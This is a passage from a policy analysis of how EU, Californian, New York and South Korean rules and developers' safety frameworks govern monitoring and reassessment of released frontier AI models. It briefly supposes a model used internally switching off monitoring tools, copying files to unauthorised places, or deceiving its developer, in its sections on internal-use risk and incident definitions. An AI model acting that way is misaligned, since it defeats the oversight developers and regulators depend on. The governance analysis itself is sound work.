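Neither California nor New York expressly requires a developer to monitor a released model. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has the same list but requires a description "in detail". If a developer promised in its framework to review usage logs every week, that promise would be binding, but a framework that relied on customer complaints and news reports would also describe a way to identify incidents.

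A good system for finding incidents can still miss a gain in capability. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or other actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a new scaffold made the security company's agent three times as successful at breaking into networks and nobody misused it, there would be no incident to find.

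The states' reporting periods begin when the developer discovers an incident or, in New York, has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This gives developers a reason to monitor less, because they will then tend to discover fewer incidents, and the laws do little to correct this incentive. Both laws require every transparency report to include a way to contact the developer, and both let members of the public report incidents directly to the state. These channels resemble some of the Code's example methods, but they depend on someone outside the company noticing and reporting a problem.

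Large frontier developers must send the state summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees. Both states keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from their public records laws.

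Internal use can be riskier than ordinary customer use. If the developer's engineers let the model write and run code on the company's systems, with access to its training software, the model might switch off a monitoring tool or copy files to an unauthorized location. The safety framework must explain how the developer assesses such risks, expressly including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

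The summaries may also contain early evidence of what customers will be able to do with the model, since a developer's staff can give it better tools and more computing power than most customers have. However, the developer only has to summarise assessments of risk from internal use. If its engineers built a scaffold that would be dangerous in a criminal's hands but posed no risk inside the company, the developer could leave it out of the summary.

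### South Korea's lifecycle duty

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's lifecycle. They must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and they must submit the results to the government. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists this article as the "Obligation to ensure AI safety" in the Act as amended in January 2026. The express monitoring duty concerns accidents, but the lifecycle duty also covers risks that have not yet caused one.

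The duty applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Under a draft government notice from September 2025, as summarised by the law firm Baker Botts, companies would have to report within one month of a material change or new risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and otherwise once a year after an initial submission. They would therefore have to report a new risk even if they had not changed the system. The pressure to comply is weak for now because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the ministry has announced a one-year grace period for most investigations and fines.

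### What a developer can see

How much of this monitoring is practical depends on where the model runs and who keeps the records. Contracts differ, so the table shows what is usually possible.

| How customers get the model | What the developer can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Requests, answers, accounts, amount of use, and fine-tuning on its servers | The customer's software, and what happens after an answer |
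| A cloud company that resells access | Whatever the contract provides, perhaps only total use | Individual requests and the identity of customers |
| An agreement not to retain customer data | Requests while the model handles them, and perhaps basic usage figures | The content of earlier requests |
| Downloadable weights | Published software, fine-tuned copies, research and reports | Private use and private fine-tuning |

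A developer can learn about a customer's scaffold from the requests it sends through the API. The security company runs its scaffold on its own computers, but the scaffold must send the model the information required to plan the next step. The requests therefore often contain the instructions, a description of each tool and the results of earlier commands. From these the developer can tell that the scaffold is running a hacking agent and roughly how well the agent is doing.

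A developer cannot easily tell whether a network's owner has agreed to a security test, because a legitimate test and a criminal intrusion may produce almost identical requests. A customer can also divide a job among several accounts, or have another company's model do the suspicious part, so that each developer sees only a fragment.

If a cloud company runs the model and keeps the logs, it may be better able than the developer to spot patterns in how the model is used. The Code's signatories recognise in a recital that cooperation with licensees and downstream companies is important and may involve agreements to share information. The recital does not oblige a cloud company to share anything, but a developer can ask for monthly usage statistics or warnings about misuse when negotiating the contract. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how their model is built into AI systems,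 but only as far as they know.

A developer that has agreed not to retain data can still have an automatic filter check each request as it arrives, but it can't review the requests later. Suppose an agent fails to break into a server 15 times and succeeds on the 16th attempt. Each request may look like routine testing, and only a record of all of them would show that the agent kept trying. If investigators later link the agent to an attack, the developer may have nothing left to examine. Signatories acknowledge in another recital that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident.

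When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer doesn't see their requests. It has to rely on leaderboards, software repositories, research and its own tests with new scaffolds. Measure 3.5 does not exempt such models, and a developer that cannot observe use arguably has more reason to test thoroughly. It also has a reason to wait before publishing the weights, because it can no longer release the model in stages once people have copies. The Code lists staged release as an example safeguard, in which the developer starts with vetted API customers and widens access based on what monitoring shows.

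Post-market monitoring ends when the developer retires the model from the market. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, use ends then too. But copies of published weights still work, and people can keep improving them with new scaffolds after the developer's duty to monitor appears to have ended.

### Privacy objections to monitoring

The most informative records are often the most sensitive. The security company's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in a hospital's network. If the developer stores these requests, anyone who breaks into its systems gets a list of targets. Doctors, lawyers and journalists have similar reasons not to want a technology company to keep or read what they send.

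Harmful use is also rare, so a search for it mostly flags harmless conversations. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and 10 of them involve serious misuse. A filter that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 9 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If employees read them all, more than 99.9% of the private conversations they read would involve no serious misuse.

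A second automatic check can considerably reduce the number of conversations employees must read. If it sends them 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, they read about 108, of which 8 are harmful. This assumes that the two filters make different mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a security company whose ordinary work looks like an attack. The developer also still has to scan every conversation, even if no person reads most of them.

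The Code addresses part of the objection. It describes its example of logging as "privacy-preserving", and other EU law still applies. Most of the eleven methods, including leaderboards, bug bounties and support for research, can work without customers' private records. Developers can often tell whether a model has become more capable from overall figures, such as the share of long jobs that succeed, or from their own tests.

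Privacy and safety conflict more when the developer needs to explain a particular case. After a serious incident, signatories have to analyse its root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful output, to the best of their knowledge. Usage totals help little with that. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the content of high-risk uses, such as automated hacking, for a short period under strict access rules, and only usage figures for everything else. The security company would then have less privacy than a customer who uses the same model to translate letters, and it would have to tell its own clients about this.

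## When a model must be assessed again and its documents updated

A developer that has signed the Code must reassess a model and update its Model Report if monitoring suggests that the report's reasons for accepting the model's systemic risks no longer hold. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. California and New York require a new report only when a developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

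### The justification in the Model Report

The official text of the Code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, sets out in Measure 7.2 what a Model Report must contain. The report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead with the model.

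Suppose the developer in the running example has a set of difficult hacking tasks and considers a model dangerous if it solves 60% of them. Its own model solves 35%. To leave a safety margin, the developer accepts the risk only up to a score of 45%. Its Model Report could then list a score above 45%, whatever tools the model is given, as a condition under which the justification no longer holds. A condition such as "a significant increase in capability" would be much less useful, because the developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether it had been met. However, Measure 7.2 does not require the conditions to be measurable.

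The 15 points between 45% and 60% are a safety margin. Every signatory must build such a margin into its decision and explain it in the report. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A margin of 15 points may be too small if all three happen at once.

The report also contains the developer's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products, and outlines how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. The AI Office can later compare both with what happened.

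### Grounds for an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, even without evidence that the risk has become unacceptable. For example, if a new tool raised the model's score from 35% to 43%, the risk would still be below the developer's limit, but a justification based on a score of 35% would be out of date. The developer would have to explain why 43% is also acceptable.

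Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for an update. The simplest is that a condition listed in the report has been met, for instance because the model scored 47% in a quarterly test. A developer gains little by listing only a few conditions, since the other grounds apply regardless.

A material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances is also a ground for reassessing the model and updating its documents. The measure lists further training, access to additional tools and more computation per answer as possible causes. A developer may therefore have to update them even if the model's weights have not changed. The ground also covers future changes, so the duty can arise while the developer is still preparing a new tool. A later section discusses whether it covers tools that other companies add.

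The way people use the model can also change. The developer may have assumed that customers would mostly use it to write text and code, with a person checking the results. If hospitals later let it run their computer networks unsupervised, the same mistake could do far more harm, even if the model's test scores have not changed.

Serious incidents and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, are also grounds. They can involve the developer's own model or a similar model, meaning one that the developer assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. If criminals used a competitor's similar model to shut down a water utility, the developer would have to consider whether it had ruled out such an attack in its own Model Report for reasons that now look wrong.

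Finally, the developer may learn that its tests were less informative than it thought. For example, a developer that had tested with only a small token budget would have reason to doubt its tests after seeing the UK AI Security Institute's results with very large budgets. A much better method of testing can be enough for this ground to apply, even if neither the model nor its use has changed.

The Code does not define a "material" change. If a model becomes much better at chess, its capabilities have arguably changed materially, but the justification for accepting its hacking risk is as strong as before. The sensible reading is that no update is necessary, because the five grounds are examples of things that undermine the justification. In closer cases, the Code's aim of limiting systemic risk is a reason to require an update, for example when a model gets better at a skill that is harmless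 in itself but useful to hackers, such as reading undocumented software.

### What a full reassessment involves

An update requires more than editing a document. Measure 1.2 requires the developer to repeat the full process of assessment and mitigation:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each one, using evaluations of the model, scenarios of how harm could occur, and estimates of how likely and how severe it would be.
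3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and begin again.

A developer that gives the model access to a command line will probably need to run new hacking tests but can keep most of its earlier analysis of harmful manipulation.

The new evaluations must meet the Code's full standard, unlike the lighter tests at trigger points. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing them for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A reassessment with substantial new testing will therefore probably take a month or more.

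If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before proceeding. The developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. In the example, it might offer the command line only to security companies whose identity it has checked.

### Deadlines for updates

The strictest deadline applies when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that makes an updated report necessary. The developer must then finish both the reassessment and the report before offering the changed model to customers. This rule does not apply to a tool that only the developer's own staff can use.

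In other cases, the developer should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. The Code doesn't specify the length. If a public leaderboard showed that the model had become twice as good at hacking, a developer could probably defend taking several weeks to run its own tests, but six months would be hard to defend because that is the routine interval for its most capable models. The developer also can't put off adjusting its safeguards until the report is ready, since Measure 1.2 requires it to adjust them continuously in response to what it learns.

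The six-month rule applies to any model that is among the developer's most capable on the market, and it requires a full reassessment even if nothing has gone wrong. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

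The exception for unchanged models does not include the word "materially", so even a small change rules it out. Suppose the developer makes eight small improvements in six months, and each raises the hacking score by two points. It might reasonably consider each one immaterial and release it without a reassessment, but together they raise the score from 35% to 51%, well past the developer's limit. The developer cannot claim that the model is unchanged, so its next six-monthly report must cover the combined effect of the improvements.

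The exception for an imminent successor saves work that would soon be out of date. But once the successor is on the market, the older model may no longer be among the developer's most capable. If so, the six-monthly reports on it stop, even if millions of people still use it, and the developer has to update its report only if it has specific grounds. If new methods of use make an old model more dangerous, the developer could easily give it too little attention, because its staff will mostly be working on newer models.

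Developers can object that these rules slow down harmless or even useful changes. For example, a company that discovers a way around its model's refusals will want to retrain the model within days. The Code allows this, because a change that only makes the model safer does not undermine the justification. The objection is stronger for ordinary product improvements, where the developer may not know whether a change is material until it has run the tests. A quick automated test can settle many of these cases, so that the developer needs the full process only for changes that noticeably affect risk.

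### Delivery to the AI Office and public summaries

An updated Model Report contains the revised information and a changelog, which gives a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report has changed. For example, an entry for version 1.2 might list new hacking results, added because customers can now give the model a command line. The changelog helps the AI Office find the new parts of a report that may be hundreds of pages long.

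Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it through its own internal approvals. The AI Office may therefore see the report on a deliberate change after customers get the new feature, and it doesn't have to approve the change in advance. For example, if the company approves the updated report on a Friday and switches on the feature the following Monday, it can send the report as late as that week's Friday. The company may make only the redactions required by national security laws that apply to it.

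To make releases easier, a developer may also deliver a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification for accepting the risks and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a new way of improving models.

The public may see none of this. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, including updates, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. Outside researchers and companies such as the security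 firm can better find and reduce risks if they know what the developer found. This is a reason to publish a summary even though a developer could argue that doing so is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report.

### Losing a safe reference model

If a model is similarly safe to a reference model, the developer can skip external evaluations, six-monthly reports and public summaries for it. These exemptions all depend on the reference model remaining safe.

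Suppose a developer sells a large model and a cheaper one, and has shown that the cheaper one is similarly safe in every respect. In March, researchers find that the large model can break into well-protected networks if it gets a much bigger token budget. The developer now has reasonable grounds to believe that the large model's risks are not acceptable, so it can no longer use that model as a safe reference. Under Appendix 2, it has six months to either find another safe reference model to which the cheaper model compares well, or apply the whole Code to the cheaper model, including all the work it had skipped.

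The six-month grace period probably covers only the skipped work, which matters because six months is a long time if the cheaper model has the same weakness. The developer has to explain in the cheaper model's own Model Report why the comparison is valid, and the finding in March undermines that explanation. Measure 7.6 would then require an update within a reasonable time, which could be much shorter than six months. If a developer has compared several models with the same reference, one finding could force it to reconsider all of them.

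### Reviews of the safety framework under the Code

The Model Report covers one model, while the safety framework describes how the company handles systemic risk in general. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to assess the framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release. They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or their adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined. A material change in even one model's capabilities can be such a ground, so the same new tool might require both an updated Model Report and an early review of the framework.

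In the assessment, the developer first examines whether its processes are appropriate for its models, given how it and others use them now and how it expects that use to change over the next 12 months. It then examines whether it has followed the framework, and records every departure since the last assessment and the reasons for it. If further departures are likely, it must plan how to prevent them.

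The developer must record any update to the framework in a changelog and send the update to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues do not require the developer to submit the assessment itself, so a developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to submit any document. The AI Office can still request records of the developer's processes and key decisions.

### Documentation for companies that build on the model

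The security company in the running example receives a shorter set of documents instead of the Model Report. These documents fall under another part of the Code, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, which implements Article 53 of the AI Act and exempts free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk.

Signatories must update the documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's release. If an accident happens in the model's fourth year, investigators can still check what the documentation contained in the second year.

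The standard form marks who may see each item:

| Information | Companies that build on the model | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate the model | Yes | No |
| Main steps of the training process | No | Yes |
| Computation needed to run a benchmark task | No | Yes |

The form has no field for the results of dangerous-capability tests. The security company might learn from an updated form that the model now works with a command line, but not that the command line makes it much better at hacking.

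A company can also request any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to integrate it, or to meet its own duties under the Act. Signatories must provide this within the usual 14 days, though they can protect their trade secrets. The security company could reasonably ask how often the model attacks machines outside the area it is supposed to test. But it can only ask about a change it knows of, and although signatories must make the standard information available without a request, the chapter does not expressly require them to alert customers to each update. A careful customer would check the form's version number regularly or have the developer promise notice in the contract.

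### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

The state laws do not require developers to keep an equivalent of the Model Report up to date. They require a transparency report by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. "Deploy" means making the model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include giving others access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model.

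Every frontier developer has to include some basic facts, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card, the document many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

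Neither statute defines "substantially modified". Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The next section examines the tests they have chosen. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they do not have to explain their test. Their test also matters less because their transparency reports do not have to discuss catastrophic risk.

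It is also unclear whether a developer modifies a model when it only adds a tool or allows more computation. The definition of a frontier model suggests that it does not. In counting training computation, the definition refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, and adding a tool is not much like fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But both laws define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and a model with a command line can influence them far more than one that only writes text. The broader reading also fits the purpose of the laws better, because a tool may affect catastrophic risk more than another round of training would. Still, a developer could reasonably argue for the narrower reading.

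The laws also do not specify whether a developer should compare a new version with the previous one or with the version in its last transparency report. If it always compares a new version with the previous one, a series of small improvements might never count as a substantial modification, even if together they would. Under the Code, the six-monthly report would cover their combined effect.

New York may clear up some of this, because the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. California's final law grants no similar power over its main definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules on them, but the legislature replaced this power with recommendations from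 the Department of Technology. Those recommendations cover the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the term "substantially modified".

The states' yearly review of safety frameworks is also looser than the Code's, because neither law specifies what the review must examine. A large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California does not define "material modification" either.

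The 30 days allowed for publishing a changed framework may let a developer release a model under a limit the public has not seen. Suppose that on 1 March a developer raises the score at which it considers a model dangerous. It releases a model under the new limit on 10 March and publishes the changed framework on 31 March. For three weeks, people could read a summary of the model's risk assessment without knowing that the developer had raised the limit. The developer must also comply with its framework, so an attorney general could argue that the published version was still binding on 10 March, but the statutes do not settle whether it was.

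New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state office and to renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in it changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a change in the model's capabilities does not by itself require a new statement.

### A model released in January 2027

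Suppose the developer in the running example has signed the Code and releases a new model on Monday, 11 January 2027. The developer has revenue of $2 billion and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model, so the model also falls under both state laws. On 12 April the developer gives customers a command line that the model can use on the developer's servers. On 12 July it doubles the model's reasoning budget, which is the number of reasoning tokens the model may generate before answering.

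| Date | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027: release | Full assessment done; Model Report to the AI Office; documentation ready for customers | Transparency report published |
| 12 April: command line | If the change is material, reassessment and updated report finished before this date | New transparency report only if this is a substantially modified version |
| 12 July: doubled reasoning budget | Same test as in April | Same test as in April |
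| Mid-October | Six-monthly update, unless the July change already led to one | No new report on the model |
| 11 January 2028 | Framework assessment due at the latest | A yearly framework review due by about this date, depending on the last one |

In April, the developer would find it hard to argue that the command line is immaterial, because the Code explicitly mentions additional tools and an agent needs a command line to attack a network. If the evaluations take 20 business days, they have to start by the middle of March. If the tool were a simple calculator instead, the developer could probably skip the April update. It would then have to send the AI Office its six-monthly report by 11 July, because the calculator still changes the model's affordances.

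The July change is harder to judge. By the rough rule of thumb for computation at the time of use, doubling the budget has about the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1.6 (2^0.7). That could be too little to matter or enough to take the model past a limit. The developer can check by running its hacking tasks with both budgets. If the score rises from 43% to 44%, the developer can probably make the change and describe it in October. If the score rises to 48%, the model has passed the 45% named in the Model Report, and the developer must complete a full reassessment before customers get the larger budget. It might then decide to keep the old budget for most customers.

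The security company would learn more from the model's documentation in April than in July. The form has a field for the tools needed to integrate the model, where the developer could describe the command line. Another field gives the computation needed for a fixed task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Customers do not see that figure, and it stays about the same when the model is allowed to generate twice as many tokens.

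In California and New York, the developer might publish nothing new about the model all year. If its framework counts only further training as a modification, neither the command line nor the larger budget would trigger a new transparency report. The January report would stay on its website with the old hacking results. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The January report was presumably reasonable in January, and the laws do not expressly require the developer to correct it. The developer would have a weaker claim to that exception if it repeated the old results in an August blog post after its own tests had shown something else.

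The European Commission explains that the Code creates no obligations of its own, so a developer that has not signed it has no six-monthly deadline in the EU. But Articles 53 and 55 still apply. If the Commission asked in August how the command line and the larger reasoning budget had changed those risks, the developer would need an answer and would have to show that its own method of assessing the change was good enough.

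## How developers' own safety frameworks set the point of reassessment

California and New York require large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a changed model needs a new transparency report. The National Law Review includes this requirement in its summary of California's SB 53. Google DeepMind has published a two-part test for making this decision. OpenAI's framework for California does not define "substantial modification". Anthropic promises risk reports on a schedule, but it does so in a voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 document.

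### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other laws. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The older policy remains voluntary. Publishing a risk report two months late would break that policy, but it would break the framework only if the framework contained the same deadline.

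OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. A separate Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach, which can go beyond the law. Because the *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both legal systems, promises that OpenAI made for the EU appear in the document that California requires it to follow. California's attorney general could argue that these promises are binding there too, and OpenAI could reply that they apply only to models under EU law.

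The other three companies also published new versions in 2026. Google DeepMind's current version dates from 17 April. Earlier that month, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a more detailed one and announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI states in the preface to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that the document complies with SB 53, and it published a new version on 30 June 2026.

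### What counts as a substantial modification

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the states' term and gives it a meaning. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a model outside the company, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it works in three steps:

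1. After a round of further training, compare the new version with the last version that had a full assessment. The comparison uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and the types of data it handles.
2. If the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, ask whether this could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Light versions of the dangerous-capability tests can help to answer this.
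3. If it could, treat the change as a substantial modification and carry out another full assessment.

The test handles some of the difficult cases well. A gain in an unrelated skill such as chess does not require a new assessment. Small improvements add up, because the comparison is with the last fully assessed version. In the earlier example of eight two-point updates, the sixth would take the hacking score past the developer's limit.

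Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about how large a change has to be. Its example of a material increase is a new version that reaches a "critical capability level", its term for a level at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. If only changes of that size counted, the developer in the earlier example could let the score rise from 35% to 43% without a new assessment. The company also normally makes the comparison after a round of training, so the framework does not clearly cover a new tool that it adds to an unchanged model.

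OpenAI comes closest to defining a substantial modification in its rules for updating a Model Report, which it treats as the same document as the states' transparency report. OpenAI promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. Its examples are further training, a serious incident, and new uses of the model or connections to OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk. Giving a model access to a command line in ChatGPT could therefore require an update. But OpenAI makes this promise only for models that fall under the AI Act, so it does not explain what would count as a substantial modification of a model sold only in the United States.

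Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An update that made a small, cheap model twice as capable would not need a separate analysis if a larger Claude model that Anthropic had already analysed was still better. This exemption is reasonable if customers can already use the larger model on similar terms, but less so if the small model has weaker safeguards or costs a tenth as much to run.

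### Schedules for reassessment

Anthropic's voluntary policy has the broadest schedule. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, including old ones, though it can analyse similar models together. The Code requires six-monthly reports only on a developer's most capable models. Since July 2026, each of Anthropic's reports has only had to describe the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 31 January described the situation on 1 January, a tool added on 2 January might not appear in a report until the end of July, almost seven months later.

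OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception for unchanged models is narrower, because it also requires propensities and affordances to be unchanged and does not allow for small changes. Under OpenAI's wording, the company might not need to update a report after giving a model a new tool. As a signatory, OpenAI still has to follow the Code's stricter wording in the EU.

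Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It sets no general interval for reassessing a released model, but it may test more often if rapid progress makes the margin between the two levels too small. It also promises "periodic" assessments once a model is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that it might undermine human control, but does not specify how often. Like OpenAI, Google has signed the Code, so it has the six-monthly duty in the EU anyway.

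METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written a framework that other companies can adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) keeps the Code's six-monthly rule and its exceptions almost word for word. It also lists points during development when the company runs lighter tests:

- each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms
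- the end of each phase of further training
- before the model gets new tools, or new teams get access to it
- before the company uses the model for important internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

A developer could easily use the same list after release. METR's example leaves a blank for the company to justify its choice of trigger points, and METR says the example is not what it would recommend without a regulatory requirement.

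### Gains made by outsiders

Google DeepMind deals with outsiders' improvements mainly by trying to predict them. It seeks to test a model with the scaffolds, computing power and other additions that people are likely to combine with it. It recognises that others may put much more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than it does in testing, so it wants its tests to be conservative. The results depend heavily on which scaffold its testers choose. A tester who considered the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 realistic would have seen only about half of what Gemini 4 Argon could do on those games.

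OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It does not try to name the scaffolds that others will build. This is sound, but a lower bound doesn't show how much more capability to plan for. If a model solves 35% of the hacking tasks in OpenAI's test, the company can't tell from the framework whether to plan for 40% or 70%. OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A powerful new public scaffold would be such a reason, but the wording does not commit OpenAI to testing the model with it.

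Anthropic's current policy has no specific rule on customers' scaffolds. It covers people who get past safeguards, and its industry-wide recommendations include protection against stolen or modified weights. A Risk Report must include any evidence about a model's capabilities that Anthropic considered, so it could cover a new scaffold. But if outsiders made a released Claude model much better at a dangerous task, the policy would not require a separate analysis before the next report.

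METR's example has a more useful trigger, because the developer repeats the full assessment when a material change affects the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk. If the developer had assumed that no available scaffold could take its model above 45%, a public scaffold that reached 50% would require a new assessment. METR's August 2025 version, which discusses risks from chemical and biological weapons, also considers customers' prompts and fine-tuning data. If these could substantially increase a model's capabilities in this area, the company may require those customers to prove their identity.

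| Framework | Schedule after release | Changes that lead to reassessment | Gains made by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No general interval | Further training that adds capability and could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Tests try to include likely scaffolds; monitoring may lead to an update |
| OpenAI | Decision on an update every six months for its most capable models under the AI Act | Further training, riskier use or connections to OpenAI's systems, serious incidents | Test results count as a lower bound; further tests are optional |
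| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Report every three to six months on all public models | Release of a significantly more capable model | No specific rule on customers' scaffolds |
| METR, example for other companies | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material change in capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances | Covered if they change the assumptions behind accepting the risk |

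Meta and xAI describe their approaches more broadly. If tests indicate that a model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows its release once Meta has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. xAI promises in its 2025 framework to "continuously review and adjust" it as capabilities and uses change. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) organises testing around three kinds of model behaviour: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills such as hacking that can be used for good or harm.

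Far more developers promise to review their safety framework than promise to retest a particular model. All twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of the five companies discussed here, explain how the company will update the policy.

### From fixed numbers to judgement

Anthropic's early policies set numerical thresholds for reassessment. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements made after training. The interval had previously been three months. METR's later example requires lighter but more frequent assessments as compute grows. It would require four over a sixteenfold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic's rule would have required two.

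The time limit mattered more for a model already on the market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a threefold yearly gain from improvements after training. At that rate, these improvements would take about 15 months to equal a fourfold increase in compute. The six-month interval therefore allowed more unassessed improvement than the old interval, but far less than the compute limit alone would have.

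Anthropic extended its three-month interval between evaluations after finishing the latest round three days late, as it disclosed in a review of its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the delay had allowed better elicitation, and that the three-month cycle made its teams test often instead of improving their methods. The review supports this explanation, because some tests had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, which had brought large gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

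It also dropped two numerical requirements in October 2024. One was a sixfold safety buffer, which the company found it could not measure confidently with its methods. The other was a rule to devote 1% of training compute to elicitation, which it replaced with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential attackers. The new standard is better in principle, since a fixed share of compute may be far too much for one risk and too little for another. But it is harder for outsiders to check than the 1% rule, because it depends on the company's estimate of what attackers would do.

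The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it would not commit to following alone. Under the current version, reassessment depends on the schedule for Risk Reports and on Anthropic's judgement of whether a model is significantly more capable, not on a compute trigger.

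### Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.6

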